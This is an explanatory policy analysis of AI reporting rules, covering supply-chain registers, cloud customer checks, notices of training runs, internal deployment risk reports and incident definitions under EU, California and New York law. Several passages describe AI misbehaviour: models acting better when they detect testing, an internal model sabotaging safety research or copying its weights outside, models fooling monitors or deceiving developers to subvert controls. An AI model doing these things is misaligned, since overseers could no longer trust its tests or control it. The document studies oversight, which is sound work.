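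The FDA also lets some medical devices through a faster process if they resemble one already on the market, but reviews have found that successive generations of devices can end up very different from the original. The EU Code has a similar shortcut for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, but with tighter limits. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant capability tests, apart from minor differences that do not materially increase the risk. The reference model must also have completed the full risk assessment, unless it came out before the Code did.

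The comparison with drugs has limits. A drug has a stated purpose, so a trial can measure whether it works and whether it harms the patients who take it. A foundation model has many uses and may put people who never use it at risk. The Ada Lovelace Institute adds that experts understand how medical products cause harm much better than they understand how foundation models do. A model might also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would, which a drug can't do, so even a well-designed test of a model justifies less confidence than a clinical trial.

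## Supply-chain information

Most people who rely on Merrick's model will encounter it only inside other organisations' products, such as a bank's loan software or a hospital's record system. When such a product goes wrong, the fault may lie with the company that sold it, with Merrick, or with one of Merrick's suppliers. A regulator cannot tell which without knowing who built each part and whose work it relies on. The Ada Lovelace Institute included supply-chain data in its 2023 list without defining it, and supply-chain reporting is still the least developed of the proposed reporting duties. None of the four AI laws requires a developer to tell an authority who provides its chips and cloud computing, or which products depend on its models.

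### The chain in both directions

*Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), which the institute published a month before its proposal, describes seven ways of arranging such a chain. They range from a company building everything itself to a company combining components bought from several suppliers. "Upstream" means closer to the raw inputs, and "downstream" means closer to the people affected.

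Firms' control over the model varies greatly between these arrangements. A firm that queries Merrick's model over the internet can do little about a fault except report it, because only Merrick can alter the model. A firm that has downloaded the model and trained it further can fix some faults itself, though it may also have caused them.

| Link | Example for Merrick | What a regulator could learn |
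|---|---|---|
| Chips and cloud computing | A chip designer; a company that rents out data centres | Who could train a large model next, and how many developers depend on one provider |
| Data suppliers and data workers | A photo library; an agency whose staff write example answers | Whom to ask about unlawful data or working conditions |
| Base model | An existing model that Merrick trained further | Whether a fault is older than Merrick's model |
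| Companies that adapt the model | A firm that fine-tunes it for recruitment | Who can fix a fault, and who may have introduced it |
| Products | Software that ranks job applicants | How far a fault has spread, and which regulators should act |
| Users and people affected | Employers and their applicants | Who may have suffered harm |

The cloud computing market is concentrated. According to Brown, Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 65% of worldwide cloud infrastructure revenue in early 2023. A competition authority can get totals like these from market analysts, but it cannot easily find out which cloud company each developer rents from. OpenAI, for example, had stopped naming its provider by 2025.

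### Mapping who depends on whom

In *Ecosystem Graphs*, Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues (2023) tried to map these links from public sources. Each point on the map is a dataset, model or application, and a line joins it to whatever its makers built it from. By 16 March 2023 the map had 262 points, from 63 organisations, and 356 lines.

One AI supply chain ends in a picture editor on a website called Clipdrop. An organisation called LAION gathered photographs that people had put on the web into a dataset, LAION-5B. Two German research groups and the company Runway trained an image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a filtered version of that dataset. Stability AI then replaced one component and offered the result to the public on Clipdrop. If the editor produces an unlawful image, the cause could lie at any of these steps.

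The map shows where one bad component could do the most damage. For example, at least five organisations had built on The Pile, a dataset from the research group EleutherAI. The map also shows how much outsiders could not find out. The entry for GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released, listed no dependencies. Companies announced more than a dozen products built on GPT-4 in one week. The researchers did not try to cover everything, since the website Hugging Face alone hosted over 150,000 models.

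The researchers listed what each entry was built from because they often could not know who had built on a given model. A product's maker usually knows which model it bought. Governments would therefore find it easier to compile a register by asking product makers which model they built on than by asking developers to list all their users.

### Tracing a fault with and without a register

Suppose a March update to Merrick's model causes it to occasionally overlook the word "no" in long documents. A bank's loan software then reads "no missed payments" as a history of missed payments. A hospital's tool summarises "no sign of cancer" as a sign of cancer. A recruiter's software rejects an applicant with no criminal convictions.

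Without a register, the three cases look unrelated. The bank gets a complaint and asks its software supplier, which asks its own supplier. Doctors notice the wrong summaries and report the tool to the medicines regulator, which investigates only that tool. The rejected applicant never learns the reason, so nobody investigates the recruiter. Merrick may eventually find and fix the fault without knowing any of these products exist.

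Suppose each company had to register its product, the model and version it uses, and a contact. The medicines regulator could look up the hospital's tool, find that it uses Merrick's March version, and ask for every other product that uses that version. It could warn the financial and equality regulators, and the equality regulator could call the recruiter before anyone had complained. The recruiter could then review the applications it rejected after the update.

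Pooling reports also makes rare faults easier to notice. If 300 products use the March version, and each has a 2% chance of producing a reported error in any month, a regulator responsible for ten of them would get one report every five months on average. A central body covering all 300 would get six a month.

When American car safety regulators find a bad batch of brakes, they can recall every car that contains them, and when several cars fail, they can look for a part the cars share. In *Ecosystem Graphs*, Bommasani and colleagues noted that the US road safety agency had recalled over 390 million cars since 1966. They were not confident that anything similar would happen in AI. If someone showed that an attacker had tampered with the LAION-5B dataset, for instance, it was unclear to them how the companies and users who depended on it would find out.

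A shared supplier suggests a common cause but doesn't prove one. If Merrick's model were in 60% of all products, two products with unrelated faults would both contain it 36% of the time. Investigators would still have to reproduce the fault, ideally in a saved copy of the version that was running when it occurred. Brown cites research that calls such copies the most important accountability mechanism for AI systems.

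Finding the cause does not guarantee a remedy either. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, 2025) compares three simplified markets for health-care AI to illustrate how a party's position and power may shape the response to harm. In one of these markets, a single company controls successive links of the supply chain. A hospital that is one of Merrick's thousands of customers can report a fault but may lack a contract strong enough to make Merrick fix it.

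### What EU developers must give their customers

The EU's AI Act requires a developer to give documentation to companies that intend to build its model into their own systems. The documentation must be enough for those companies to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own legal obligations. It includes the model's intended tasks, its licence, the technical requirements for using it, and the type and origin of its training data. Under the Code of Practice, signatories will normally answer requests for further information within 14 days. Open-source models are exempt unless they fall in the Act's higher tier.

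This documentation helps the hospital's supplier before it buys. The supplier might learn that Merrick's model is unreliable with long documents, if Merrick knows. The documentation is much less useful once the March fault appears, because Merrick does not have to keep a list of the products built on its model or send one to the AI Office. The European Commission can require a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but somebody would first have to work out who was using it.

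Companies that receive documents may also fail to read them or to accept responsibility for anything in them. Brown describes interviews with 27 AI practitioners who consistently acknowledged harms but thought that dealing with them was someone else's job.

The EU already has parts of a register. The public summary of training data must name any existing model that the developer modified, which covers one upstream link. The AI Act also provides for a database of high-risk systems, including recruitment software, but does not require entries to name the base model. Adding that field would give regulators a partial register with very little extra work.

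### Identifying cloud customers

Upstream, governments have mostly wanted to know who is renting enough computing power to train a powerful model. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*, from the law firm Baker Botts, explains that the companies would also have to tell the government when foreigners used their services to train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

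AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) would require cloud companies to collect a foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses before opening an account. They would also have to identify anyone who owned at least a quarter of a corporate customer, and keep the records for two years after the account closed. Foreign companies that resell American cloud services would need similar customer-identification programmes. American customers would be exempt, so officials would learn nothing about Merrick from the rule if it were American.

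The proposal has never become a final rule, and its two parts now have different prospects. The identity checks come from Executive Order 13984, according to the official notice reproduced by Justia (2024), and that order can still support them. It relies on a national emergency over cyberattacks, which the president renewed in March 2026 (Federal Register, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, 2026). The duty to report AI training came from President Biden's 2023 order, which President Trump revoked. The government could still finalize the identity checks, but after almost three years it seems to have other priorities.

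One of those is a licensing rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Until then, American export controls did not stop a foreign data centre from renting out chips remotely to customers in countries where shipping the same chips would have required a licence, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP" to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.

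A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 1,000 × 16, or 16,000, so the threshold is equivalent to 750 such chips. Running continuously, they would take about five months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and more than four years to reach the US threshold of 10^26. The rule therefore starts to apply well below the scale of a frontier training run.

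The rule also contains a small reporting duty. Exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but shipments to recipients with American headquarters are exempt on condition of regular reports, which are monthly according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. These reports should help officials follow the chips, but a record of shipments does not show what anyone trains on them.

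These measures serve security agencies. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule to stop companies using foreign data centres to get around export restrictions. An equality regulator has no use for a customer's internet address, and export officials have little use for the name of a recruitment product. A single supply-chain report for both would collect a lot of information that most of its readers did not need. It makes more sense for cloud companies to report very large customers to a security body, and for product makers to report their base models to a central register.

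In *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), ITIF, a Washington think tank, objects that the identity checks could distract cloud companies from stopping real attacks. It doubts that the checks would have caught Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state-sponsored hackers who used valid accounts. This is a good argument against checking every foreign account, but a weaker one against reporting large training runs. A hacker may need only a few servers, whereas anyone renting thousands of chips for months is a major customer whose identity the cloud company would want to know anyway. Such a customer could still hide behind a shell company or divide the work among several providers.

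### Monitoring use after release

Even a complete record of suppliers and products would not show how much people use each product, or for what. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, argue that governments should collect this information after release and connect it to evidence of harm. Their suggested data points include:

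- the number of users and the total volume of use
- use by industry and by region
- how long a model is unavailable each month
- what people use an application for, such as screening CVs or therapy
- how far an application can use other tools, such as a web browser

Much of this information would have to come from companies other than the developer. Mistral, for example, developed a model that Microsoft hosts on its cloud service, so Microsoft handles the requests. A company that builds an application on the model knows more about what its users are doing.

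In the earlier example, a register would lead the medicines regulator from the hospital to the recruiter. Usage figures might then show that the recruiter had screened 200,000 applicants since March while the hospital had summarised 900 patients' records. That would help regulators decide where to send their staff. Regulators could also act before anything went wrong. For example, if most employers screened CVs with products built on the same two models, an equality regulator would know which models to test first.

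Stein and colleagues suggest that governments could begin with voluntary requests, but warn that the companies with the best relationships might then provide most of the data. They cite the Digital Economy Act 2017 as a model for compulsory requests, since it lets Britain's Office for National Statistics make businesses answer surveys. A survey about AI use would give policymakers reliable totals, but it would not give regulators a list of businesses to contact in a recall, because statistics offices normally keep individual answers confidential.

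Little of this has since become a reporting duty. The EU Code commits developers in the higher tier to monitor their models after release, for instance through user feedback and privacy-preserving analysis of usage records. This monitoring is meant for reassessing severe risks, and developers do not have to report use by industry or region. The AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them, which would cover the recruiter's software but not most uses of Merrick's model. The American state laws require developers to disclose a model's intended uses but not its actual ones.

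### What developers do not know or want to keep private

Developers often cannot say who uses their models downstream. Brown cites research showing that even a company that builds a system for a particular client may not know how the client later uses it. If Merrick sells through a cloud platform, the platform may have the customer list.

This is a serious problem if Merrick must report the whole chain, but each company could instead report only its direct suppliers and customers. EU food law has worked this way since 2005. A food business must be able to name the businesses it bought from and sold to, and inspectors connect the records when something goes wrong. A small software company could name its base model in one line on a form, which is much easier than testing that model for bias.

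Open-weight models are harder to track. Stein and colleagues point out that if a company runs one on rented computers, the host still has usage data. But anyone can run the model on their own hardware, where nobody else sees what they do. A register would therefore be useful for tracing faults but almost useless against deliberate misuse. It would include a hospital supplier that had downloaded Merrick's model, since the supplier would have to declare it, but would miss a criminal running the same model at home.

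Developers of open-weight models could still act on known faults. Brown compares the problem to a European data protection rule under which a company that must erase published personal data must take reasonable steps to inform others using it. By that standard, Merrick could post a warning on the model's download page and email anyone who had registered, without having to find every copy.

Usage figures and customer lists are also commercially sensitive. Stein and colleagues accept that figures by industry or region could show competitors where to look for new business, but add that publishing a limited amount might encourage useful competition. They also warn that commercial interests have sometimes conflicted with public safety where governments have promised companies full confidentiality. A customer list needs more protection than totals because rivals could use it to approach Merrick's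 customers, and an attacker who knew of a weakness in the March version could use it to choose targets. Regulators could publish totals by industry and keep the names private until they had to warn someone.

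## Notice of training runs and of models used inside the company

A register of products would cover only the models that companies sell or give away. Developers use their newest models themselves first, often for weeks or months, and may never release some of them.

### Why a report at release comes late

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, note that Anthropic's staff had an early version from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. Anthropic then gave the model only to a small group of cybersecurity partners, saying that a general release would help attackers. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it in 2023. These periods of internal use have probably become shorter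 since, though outsiders often cannot tell how long they are.

A model can be more dangerous before its release than after. Developers often keep "helpful-only" versions for research, which comply with any request because they lack the usual safeguards. An internal model may also be able to change the company's code or start training runs, which a customer's chatbot cannot do. Delaney and colleagues worry that such a model might do harm without being told to, for instance by sabotaging safety research or copying its weights to an outside computer. An employee might also steal the model or use it to attack someone.

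Some models may never be released. Axios (2026) reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A law that requires a report at release would not cover a model that is only used internally.

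The transparency reports that California and New York require, and the model reports that go to the EU's AI Office, are due only when a model is released. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that until then, the AI Office mainly has developers' general safety frameworks.

### How much warning each tool gives

Suppose Merrick trains a new model from 1 January to 31 March using 2 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for both the EU and the American laws to apply. Its staff start using the model on 10 April, and the model goes on sale on 1 July. For the table, suppose also that Merrick takes all the time each rule allows, that its quarterly summary is due on 30 June, and that it gives the US government the full 30 days of voluntary access.

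| Tool | Merrick acts by | Warning before release | Compared with first internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice at the start of training | 1 January | 181 days | 99 days before |
| EU notice that the run will cross the compute threshold | 15 January | 167 days | 85 days before |
| Update within 14 days of riskier internal use, as Delaney and colleagues propose | 24 April | 68 days | 14 days after |
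| Voluntary pre-release access for the US government | 1 June | 30 days | 52 days after |
| California's quarterly summary of internal risks | 30 June | 1 day | 81 days after |
| Public report at release | 1 July | None | 82 days after |

How much warning a quarterly summary gives depends largely on luck. If Anthropic had sent one on 31 March 2026 that covered Mythos Preview, California would have had seven days' warning of the model's announcement.

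If the danger is that the model misbehaves inside Merrick or that somebody steals it, only a notice sent before 10 April arrives in time. But a notice sent in January cannot include test results, because nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Regulators therefore need both an early notice and a fuller report later.

### Notice that a training run has begun

Mulani and Whittlestone, in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, the voluntary scheme on which the Ada Lovelace Institute drew in 2023, describe a report that grows as the model does. A developer would file it before training, add to it during training, and complete it before and after release. Ideally, the government would have it at least a month before training and again a month before release. It would include:

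- the compute and training time
- the number and type of chips, where they are and who provides them
- what the model is for and how well the developer expects it to perform
- every test the developer has run on it so far, with the results

Officials could learn something even from the first version. If Merrick's last model used 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and the next will use 2 × 10^26, they can expect a considerably more capable model and arrange for experts to test it in April. Mulani and Whittlestone thought one policy manager and two technical experts could run the scheme, but that was in 2023, when there were far fewer large models.

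Article 52 of the EU's AI Act imposes a similar legal duty. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that a model will cross it. Companies plan their largest runs in advance, so the second condition usually applies first. The AI Office learns that a model is coming, but the Act does not require the developer to wait for a reply.

The United States nearly adopted a lasting reporting duty of its own. Section 4.2 of President Biden's 2023 order directed the Commerce Department to require periodic reports on the largest models and computing clusters, according to Barker's *Commerce BIS Proposes Rule to Require Reporting from Companies*. A computing cluster is a group of chips that work together, usually in one data centre. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development* (2024) explains that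 the legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, groups the American requirements under four headings. Companies were to notify the government of frontier training runs, describe their security, report large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and share the results of safety tests.

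In September 2024 the department's export-control bureau, BIS, proposed a rule to make this routine. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* describes a requirement for companies to report quarterly and then answer the bureau's questions. The reports would also have covered activities planned for the next six months, so if Merrick had settled its plans that far ahead, its run would have appeared in a report at least three months before training began.

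The proposal would have let officials question companies and required companies to report their computing clusters, a combination that no current American law has. The standard report could have been short, because officials could have asked for more detail when something looked unusual. They could also have checked the training reports against the cluster reports. If a company owned enough chips to finish a 10^26 FLOP run in a month but had declared no runs, officials could have asked how the company was using them.

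The think tank Center for Data Innovation objected to the proposal's reliance on compute thresholds in Omaar (2024), *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*. The department never finalised the rule after President Trump revoked the order, so no one could see how well the scheme worked. Belfield had expected notice of training runs to develop into mandatory risk assessments, and perhaps into regulators approving each run beforehand.

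In June 2026 President Trump issued his own order, which called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) casts doubt on whether the framework is voluntary in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which were available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

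Officials can run their own tests if they have access to a finished model, but not if they only receive a notice. But an access period that counts back from release is useless for a model that the developer never releases. The framework is also hard for outsiders to assess, because the administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November, according to The Information.

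### What the laws require about internal use

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to send the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its own frontier models. Developers submit these summaries confidentially through Cal OES's web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, which repeats the law's wording. The summary is due every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and reports to the office in writing. New York's law has a nearly identical requirement.

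This wording could let a model go unreported in several ways. The duty is to summarise assessments, so a company that made none during a quarter could argue that it had nothing to send. The summary concerns catastrophic risk, so it might not mention a model that had doubled the speed of the company's research but seemed safe. A company could also propose a six-monthly schedule and argue that this was reasonable. On Merrick's dates, a summary due at the end of September would reach the state three months after the public could buy the model.

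The EU's position is less clear. Kwon and Casper note that the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models refer only to placing a model on the market. But they cite one of the Act's recitals, which explain how to read the law. Under this recital, a model should count as being on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. They conclude that the Act would cover most models that companies rely on internally.

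That conclusion seems too confident, because the same recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Merrick could argue that a model that only helps its researchers falls within the exception. The AI Office could reply that research on the next product is essential to providing it. No court has settled the question.

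### Three gaps in the laws

Kwon and Casper compared the EU rules, the California and New York laws, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025. They found three gaps that could let internal models escape oversight.

California and New York require a developer to review its risk assessments before using a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. If 20 of Merrick's engineers try the model on 10 April and 2,000 employees are relying on it by 20 May, Merrick could defend either date, or any date between them, as the start of extensive use.

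One remedy is to define internal use by what the model does, such as whether it has access to sensitive systems or does work that the company depends on. This fits the risk well but relies on the company's description. Another is to require a report once a model's internal use passes a threshold of total computing. Suppose Merrick's threshold were 10^24 FLOP. With 400 billion parameters and two operations per parameter, each token takes 8 × 10^11 FLOP, so Merrick would reach the threshold after 1.25 trillion tokens. If each employee's agents generated 20 million tokens a day, 2,000 employees would reach it in about a month, while 20 testers would need more than eight years. A regulator could check the total against Merrick's computing records, but the threshold would miss a small team that used the model for something dangerous.

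Assessments of an internal model can go out of date because the company can alter it every day, whereas a product for sale has to stay fairly stable for its customers. The company also decides which changes are important enough to report. If each day's changes raised the model's success rate at some task by 1% of its previous value, none would look important, but over the 81 days between 10 April and 30 June, a success rate of 20% would rise to about 45%.

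Delaney and colleagues sensibly propose that the developer compare its current model with the last one it fully assessed, rather than with yesterday's version. A company would need to send an update within 14 days if its case for using the model safely no longer held. The quarterly report would remain as a backstop for small changes that had added up.

The most serious gap in what regulators know concerns unreleased models. A regulator can normally demand information from a company only if the law covers that company's activities, which depends on facts such as how much compute a model used and what the company does with it. For an unreleased model, only the company has those facts, and the regulator cannot demand them until it has shown that the law applies.

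The federal bill would let the government request a developer's code, training data and model weights, which is far more than California receives, but officials would have to know which developers to ask. The bill's main penalty applies to releasing a model without complying, so a company that released nothing could ignore the law for years unless an employee reported it.

In practice, few companies can afford a frontier training run, and officials can name most of them. New York's register will add a formal list. Regulators have more trouble finding out about models than about companies. An official may know all about Merrick and still have no reason to ask about a model that nobody outside the company has heard of.

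A duty to give notice breaks the circle because it does not depend on a request. Merrick knows how large its planned run is and must report it. A dishonest company could still stay silent, but it could no longer excuse its silence by saying that nobody had asked.

Kwon and Casper also argue that internal use may have no clear starting point, since a model can gradually go from an experiment to an everyday tool. This is often true, but developers can create a starting point. Before letting its staff use Mythos Preview widely, Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test whether it behaved as intended. A law could require a brief notice at that stage.

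### What a report on an internal model should contain

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, suggest questions in four categories. Their questions also cover released models that the developer uses for sensitive work, such as training or testing other models. They admit that answering the questions in each category could do some harm.

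| Category | Sample questions | Risks they concede |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How does the model score on tests of AI research skill? Where is it much more capable than public models? What share of the company's internal computing does it use? | Competitors could learn about a new training run or speed up their own research |
| Usage | Which tasks does it do? Does it work without human direction for minutes, hours or days? | Competitors could copy new ways of working, and the company could face unwelcome scrutiny |
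| Safety mitigations | How does the company monitor it? Has anyone tested whether it can fool the monitors? | Attackers, or the model itself, could learn how to avoid the safeguards |
| Governance | Who has access? Which uses does the company forbid? | Companies might avoid examining themselves closely, or use a rival's weaker rules to excuse their own |

Charnock and colleagues would have developers report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. They would publish a general summary and give regulators or trusted outside experts the details. If a company will answer only a few questions, they would start with these four:

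1. Which worrying behaviours does it watch for, and what will it do if it sees them?
2. How do its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models?
3. What safeguards does it have?
4. What proportion of changes to its training process does a human expert review, and how?

The second and fourth questions are the most useful to a regulator. An answer to the second could reveal that a company has a model much better at hacking than anything on sale. The answer to the fourth is a number that regulators can compare from one quarter to the next. If Merrick's experts reviewed 90% of changes in March and 30% in June, its models would be shaping their successors with much less supervision. Merrick would also need to report how carefully the experts reviewed the changes, because a person who approves 500 a day can't be checking them properly.

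Delaney and colleagues sensibly recommend that a developer writing such a report give the strongest arguments against its conclusion that the model is safe, and explain why it left out any evidence a reader would expect. They also recommend describing safeguards against disloyal employees in a separate confidential annex, since such employees could use the details to get round them.

A regulator would still need to decide how much risk is too much. Delaney and colleagues suggest that internal use of a model should not add meaningfully to the risk from AI that is already public. That standard is workable while public models are fairly safe, but it would become more lenient each time a competitor released a dangerous model.

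### Reports on AI that does AI research

Of the ways companies use models internally, AI research now worries legislators most. If models can do more of the work of building their successors, progress may speed up, and the successors may arrive before anyone has prepared for them. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human help. A company may also hold back a model that is good at research to avoid helping competitors, so the model's effects might first show up in the speed of the company's own work.

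Delaney and colleagues list several ways to measure this from inside a company:

- the share of real engineering tasks in its own code that the model can complete
- the computing spent on experiments that AI designed, compared with those that people designed
- spending on running models for research, compared with researchers' salaries
- comparisons of AI, human and mixed teams on the same research tasks
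- staff surveys about how much faster they work

Some companies already collect such figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year of 250 days.

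Staff surveys are easier to misread. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's staff became four times as productive, on average, with Mythos Preview. This does not mean that Anthropic's models improved four times as fast, because researchers who write code more quickly may still have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Delaney and colleagues warn that the answers also depend on the question's wording. A regulator should therefore ask developers to share the wording and use the same questions each time, and should give more weight to the trend than to any single figure.

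On 18 November 2026 the Governor of California announced that a state report had recommended transparency into automated AI research and a power to cap recursive self-improvement. Legislators followed with two bills on 7 December. AB 1, which would strengthen SB 53, would treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk, according to Mowshowitz. The quarterly summaries of internal risks would then probably have to cover it.

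Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, goes much further. It would require developers to report publicly each month on how they divide their computing among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adds that these "frontier visibility reports" would also cover the capabilities of a developer's models and staff surveys on how much AI speeds up their work. The requirement would apply to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research and have trained a model above the bill's compute threshold.

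The bill would also cap the share of computing that these companies could devote to frontier research, and make them wait before using a new model for that research. The legislature has not yet set the percentage or the length of the wait. Lifland and colleagues, who support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, expect the reports to account for only a small part of the bill's effect. But without reports, officials could not tell whether a company was keeping to the cap.

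Lifland and colleagues also see weaknesses. The cap would start on 1 April 2027, but independent checks on the reports would not begin until 1 October 2028, and the regulator would have no power to audit the figures itself during those 18 months.

The bill also lets each developer choose how to count its computing, which could change the result considerably. Suppose Merrick uses half its chips for research, using 16-bit numbers, and half to serve customers, using 8-bit numbers. Chips can often do twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit operations in the same time. Research would then take up a third of Merrick's computing if it counts operations, but half if it counts chip hours. Merrick could therefore meet a 40% cap on research only by counting operations. The law needs to specify one method before it sets a cap.

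### Whether reports would leak strategy or speed up a race

Developers have reason to fear that competitors would learn from these reports. If a rival knew that Merrick had begun a very large run on 1 January, it could guess that a new model would follow in the summer and hurry to release its own first. A rival that saw Merrick move half its computing into automated research might feel it had to do the same. Charnock and colleagues concede both points. A reporting duty that made companies race would undermine its own purpose.

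The danger depends heavily on who reads the report. A confidential notice with a date, a location and an amount of compute gives competitors nothing unless it leaks. Mulani and Whittlestone propose limiting access to a few trusted officials and agreeing rules with developers on how to pass information on. A leak would still be damaging, especially if a foreign intelligence service learned where a company kept a valuable unreleased model. Developers could therefore leave the location out of the routine notice and give it only to officials who need it.

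The objection is much stronger against monthly public reports like those in SB 27. Publishing only an industry total would not fully solve the problem. If three companies reported, each could subtract its own figure and learn the combined total of the other two. Delaying publication would protect strategy better, since competitors could learn little about a company's next move from a six-month-old figure. But it would make the report less useful to outsiders who want to know how fast research is moving now. The best compromise is probably to send current figures to the regulator and publish them later.

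Secrecy can also fuel a race. Companies that cannot see what their competitors are doing may assume the worst, and rumours of a breakthrough can create as much pressure as a published figure. OpenAI and Anthropic have also volunteered figures that make their research look faster, so competitors already have some reason to hurry. A compulsory report would add the most when it revealed a jump that a company would have preferred to hide. Competitors might react to that jump, but it is also the information a government would most need.

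SB 27 might restrain such a reaction, because a company already at the cap could not move more of its computing into research. But developers outside California's jurisdiction could still react, and nobody has tested how companies behave under a rule like this. That uncertainty is a good reason to begin with confidential reports, which would give officials the same facts with less risk of setting off a race.

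## Incident reports

Most of the reports discussed so far are due on a set date or at a set stage of a model's development, whereas developers file incident reports because something has gone wrong. These reports can show how a model behaves in conditions its testers never planned for, but they reach a regulator only if the event meets the law's definition of an incident, and California's definition covers very few events.

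### Hazards, near misses and harm

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting systems in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals. They distinguish hazards from incidents. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, such as the fault that makes Merrick's model overlook the word "no". An incident is an event that harmed someone or could have. An incident that harmed no one is a near miss.

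Suppose the hospital's tool turns "no sign of cancer" into "sign of cancer". The error is a near miss if a doctor checks the original scan and corrects the summary, but it causes harm if the patient has an unnecessary operation. Merrick's model made the same mistake in both cases, so an engineer could learn as much from the near miss as from the harm. A law that requires reports only of harm would not cover the near miss.

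### What California and the EU count

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident". According to the statute's text in AGORA, this means any of the following:

1. unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorized changes to or copying of them, if someone dies or is physically injured as a result
2. harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
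3. a loss of control over a frontier model that kills or physically injures someone
4. a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" and outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior"

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

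A single injury is enough to meet California's threshold for the first and third categories. The 50-death threshold that news reports often give applies only to the second and fourth, which depend on the definition of catastrophic risk.

The EU's AI Act uses the term "serious incident". The definition, in SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

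- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Code of Practice applies these categories to the largest models and adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights.

| Law | Event | Deadline | Who receives the report |
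|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| All three states | Incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
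| EU Code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | AI Office |
| EU Code | Death of a person | 10 days | AI Office |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | AI Office |

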